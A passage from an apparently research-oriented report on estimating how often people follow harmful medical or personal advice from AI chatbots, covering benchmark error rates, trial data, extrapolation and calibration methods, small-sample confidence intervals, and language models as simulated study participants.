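Researchers can safely measure the first share by asking models questions and having experts grade the answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, based a test on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice about a patient. For each case, three doctors rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three rated severely harmful, or left out one that all three rated severely harmful to omit.

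In 2026 tests of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, each system made a severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which endanger only people who treat the answer as complete. A patient whose chatbot doesn't mention going to the hospital may go anyway. If a fifth of the severe errors were harmful recommendations, even the worst system would have made a harmful recommendation in only about 5% of cases. People also don't necessarily copy an answer in full. When 101 doctors worked on the same cases, those with access to GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate recommendations that it had made.

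Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not real-world rates of harm. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and doctors described them in medical language. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. Doctors graded four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe.

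GPT-4o's figure in that study was 13%, but in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. The first figure is more than 100 times the second, but it covers only answers to medical questions, while the second covers every message in conversations about health, careers, relationships and hobbies. The trial's researchers also read only the messages that a filter had flagged. An estimate of harm should therefore take the rate of dangerous answers and the rate at which people follow them from the same kind of conversation.

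### An example from the British trial

Without the filter, 0.96% of participants in the trial would have received at least one potentially harmful answer. Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. If people followed harmful answers as often as safe ones, about 0.7% of participants (0.0096 × 0.756), or 17 of the 2,302, would have acted on a harmful answer. If they followed harmful answers a quarter as often, the figure would be about 0.2%, or four people.

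Neither figure is an estimate yet, because nobody knows how often people follow harmful answers compared with safe ones. The quarter is a guess, and the trial couldn't measure the real ratio because of the filter. Even if the 0.96% is exact, the share who would have acted on a harmful answer could be anywhere from zero to 0.96%.

The other inputs are also uncertain:

- The 75.6% covers whole conversations. If people follow only 13% of individual suggestions, as in the earlier calculation, about 0.12% of participants would have acted on a single harmful one.
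- Some of the "potentially harmful" answers may have been unlikely to cause serious harm.
- The 0.96% comes from only 22 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%.
- People who receive harmful answers may differ from other users. The researchers found no sign that harmful answers were more common when problems were more severe, but the trial left out people in crisis.

Researchers could replace the guess of a quarter with a ratio from a safe experiment. In a vignette or proxy task, they could give one group a safe answer and another group a harmful one, then compare how many people follow each. If 60% followed the safe answer and 24% the harmful one, the ratio would be 0.4 and the result for the British trial would be about 0.3%. The result would hold even if both percentages were far too high, as long as they were too high by the same factor. The ratio would be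 wrong if, for example, participants had no packet to check, because checking the packet at home protects people from a harmful dose without stopping them from taking a safe one.

### Extrapolating from mild advice

Researchers can safely give people advice that is mildly unpleasant to follow. A chatbot might tell participants to drink something bitter, skip lunch or hold a hand in cold water. If fewer people follow the advice as it becomes more unpleasant, researchers can use the trend to estimate how many would follow advice that is too dangerous to test.

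Suppose participants rate how serious the possible consequences of each act are from 1 to 10, and the study produces these invented results:

| Seriousness | Share who follow the advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 36% |

A straight line through these points falls by 8 percentage points per level, so it predicts that 4% of people would follow advice at level 8. At level 9 it predicts −4%, which is impossible. Statisticians usually prefer a logistic curve, which flattens out as it approaches zero. This curve also fits the four results almost perfectly, but it predicts 13% at level 8, more than three times the straight line's prediction.

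The usual check is to leave out the highest level, fit the trend to the others and see whether it predicts the missing result. Both trends pass here because both predict 36% at level 4. Even if the logistic curve is correct, its prediction at level 8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 24% with 200 people at each level.

Both trends also assume that people's behaviour doesn't change abruptly between levels 4 and 8. People who put up with a cold hand might refuse anything that could kill them, in which case far fewer than 4% might follow the advice. Trends can also reverse. In the British trial, reported following peaked at moderately severe problems, so a researcher who had studied only mild and moderate ones might have expected it to keep rising.

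People's decisions depend on how serious an act seems to them. A doctor might rate a harmful dose at 9 while the patient, who sees nothing unusual about it, rates it at 2. In the invented results, 52% would take the dose. For a hidden danger like this, extending the trend to level 9 would greatly underestimate how many people follow the advice.

### Correcting a cheap study

Asking people what they would do is much cheaper than observing them. Researchers can try to get the benefits of both through calibration, which means measuring one harmless act both ways and using the difference to correct people's answers about other acts.

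For instance, suppose 50% of people in a vignette say they would follow a chatbot's advice to walk for half an hour with a sore back, but step counters show that only 30% of similar people do. In another vignette, 20% say they would take a harmful dose. (These numbers are invented.) There are several ways to apply the correction:

| Correction | Corrected share who take the dose |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 30/50 | 12% |
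| Reduce the odds by the same factor as for walking | About 10% |
| Subtract 20 percentage points | 0% |

All three are exactly right for walking, so the researchers can't choose between them without measuring a second act.

All three could also be wrong for the dose, because swallowing tablets takes less effort than walking and someone in severe pain may be less cautious than someone reading a vignette. If 25% of people would take the dose in real life, the uncorrected 20% is closer than any of the corrected figures.

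Economists have found that such errors can go in either direction. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a review of 77 studies in which the median amount people said they would pay exceeded what they really paid by as much as 39%. But in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people's real bids to avoid eating unpleasant foods were higher than their hypothetical ones. The usual correction, which lowers hypothetical figures, would have increased the error in that study.

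The vignette studies described earlier would also have needed very different corrections. Researchers would have had to multiply the Swiss survey's rejection rate by about 1.8, the German survey's invitation rate by about 0.9 and the forecast for Hofling's nurses by about 16. Effects sometimes need less correction than levels, as Hainmueller and colleagues found with their best design.

A simulation can also be accurate for one outcome and inaccurate for another. Wagner describes an experiment in which people understood a robot's directions about equally well whether they saw a virtual robot, a video of a real one or the robot itself. The match was less consistent for his laboratory's simulated evacuations. He suggests using simulations to test many factors and realistic experiments to check the most promising ones.

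Researchers who calibrate a vignette should likewise use several harmless acts that differ in effort, unpleasantness and urgency. If a correction based on some of these acts fails to predict how people respond to the others, the researchers shouldn't apply it to a harmful dose.

### What 26 out of 26 shows

All 26 people in the staged fire by Robinette and colleagues followed the robot. It would be a mistake to conclude that everyone would, even in an identical experiment, because 26 people is a small sample. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval hides this:

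*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When the observed share *p* is 1, the part after the ± is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in small tests of language models and recommend other methods. One exact method finds the true share at which 26 out of 26 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

*p*²⁶ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.87

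The two methods that Bowyer and colleagues prefer, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, also give a lower limit of about 87%. For the 13 people the robot had guided badly earlier, the exact lower limit is only 75%. For the follow-up in which two of six people went into the dark room, the exact interval runs from 4% to 78%.

These intervals account only for chance differences in who took part. The 87% applies to similar people in the same building, with the same robot, smoke and exits. If participants followed the robot because they trusted the researchers to keep them safe, the share in a real fire could be far below 87%.

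A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't improve validity. Suppose 20% of people would follow a robot in a real fire, but 60% follow it in a staged one. If a study with 26 participants finds 60%, its 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 79%. With 2,600 participants, the interval is about 58% to 62%. Neither interval contains the true 20%, and the larger study looks more trustworthy. If researchers have money for 2,600 participants, they may learn more by dividing them among several stagings.

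### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate participants. They describe a person to the model, give it the chatbot's advice and record its answers. A simulated person can't be harmed, so researchers can test advice however dangerous it is. How useful the answers are depends on how closely they match those of real people.

Models are fairly good at predicting which version of a message will have the larger effect. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies published after the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But the predicted effects were too large, at around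 twice the real size according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

If a simulation predicts that a warning will reduce following by 10 percentage points, the real reduction may be only 5. Detecting a 5-point reduction would take about four times as many participants, so researchers who planned their sample around the simulation would probably miss the effect.

Models do worse on interactions, such as whether a warning works better for one kind of user than another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. GPT-4 also produced some significant effects where the original studies had found none.

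Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. For individuals, the simulated results led to the same conclusions as the human results in all three. For groups, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in five of six comparisons, but their size could be wrong. The researchers recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

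The most relevant test concerns reliance on AI itself. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. When the AI sounded sure, they relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. When it sounded unsure, they did so only 6% to 15% of the time. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same choice to simulated users:

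| Prediction | Average error in the share who rely on the AI | Average error in the differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best simulated users | 22.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Assuming the subject makes no difference | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Repeating the study with new people (calculated) | – | 3.5 points |

The second row uses the human averages for each level of certainty, so researchers couldn't have made that prediction in advance. One small model looked up the answer every time. Wang and Hu tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. Training on human data also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies outside the training data.

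People's responses to dangerous advice may be especially hard to simulate with language models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when a small change in wording greatly changed the meaning. "Two tablets every eight hours" and "eight tablets every two hours" differ in this way. Developers also train many models to be careful about medicines, so a simulated patient may be more cautious than a real one.

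Some researchers use simulated answers to supplement human data instead of replacing them. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways to do this. In the simplest version, researchers predict everyone's answer with a model, test a small random group of real people and correct for the model's average error:

corrected share = average prediction for everyone + (real share − average prediction) in the tested group

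Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 10,000 people would follow a piece of harmless advice. Researchers test 200 of them, and 25% follow it, although the model predicted 38% for that group. The model's prediction was 13 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 people is 40% − 13% = 27%. This estimate can be more precise than one based on the 200 people alone if the model is good at predicting which people are more likely to follow the advice.

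For a harmful dose, researchers can't ethically measure the real share of people who follow the advice, so they can't calculate the correction. They could use a correction calculated from harmless advice, but it might fail for the same reasons as a correction to a vignette. A better model wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody could check its predictions about harmful doses against what people do.
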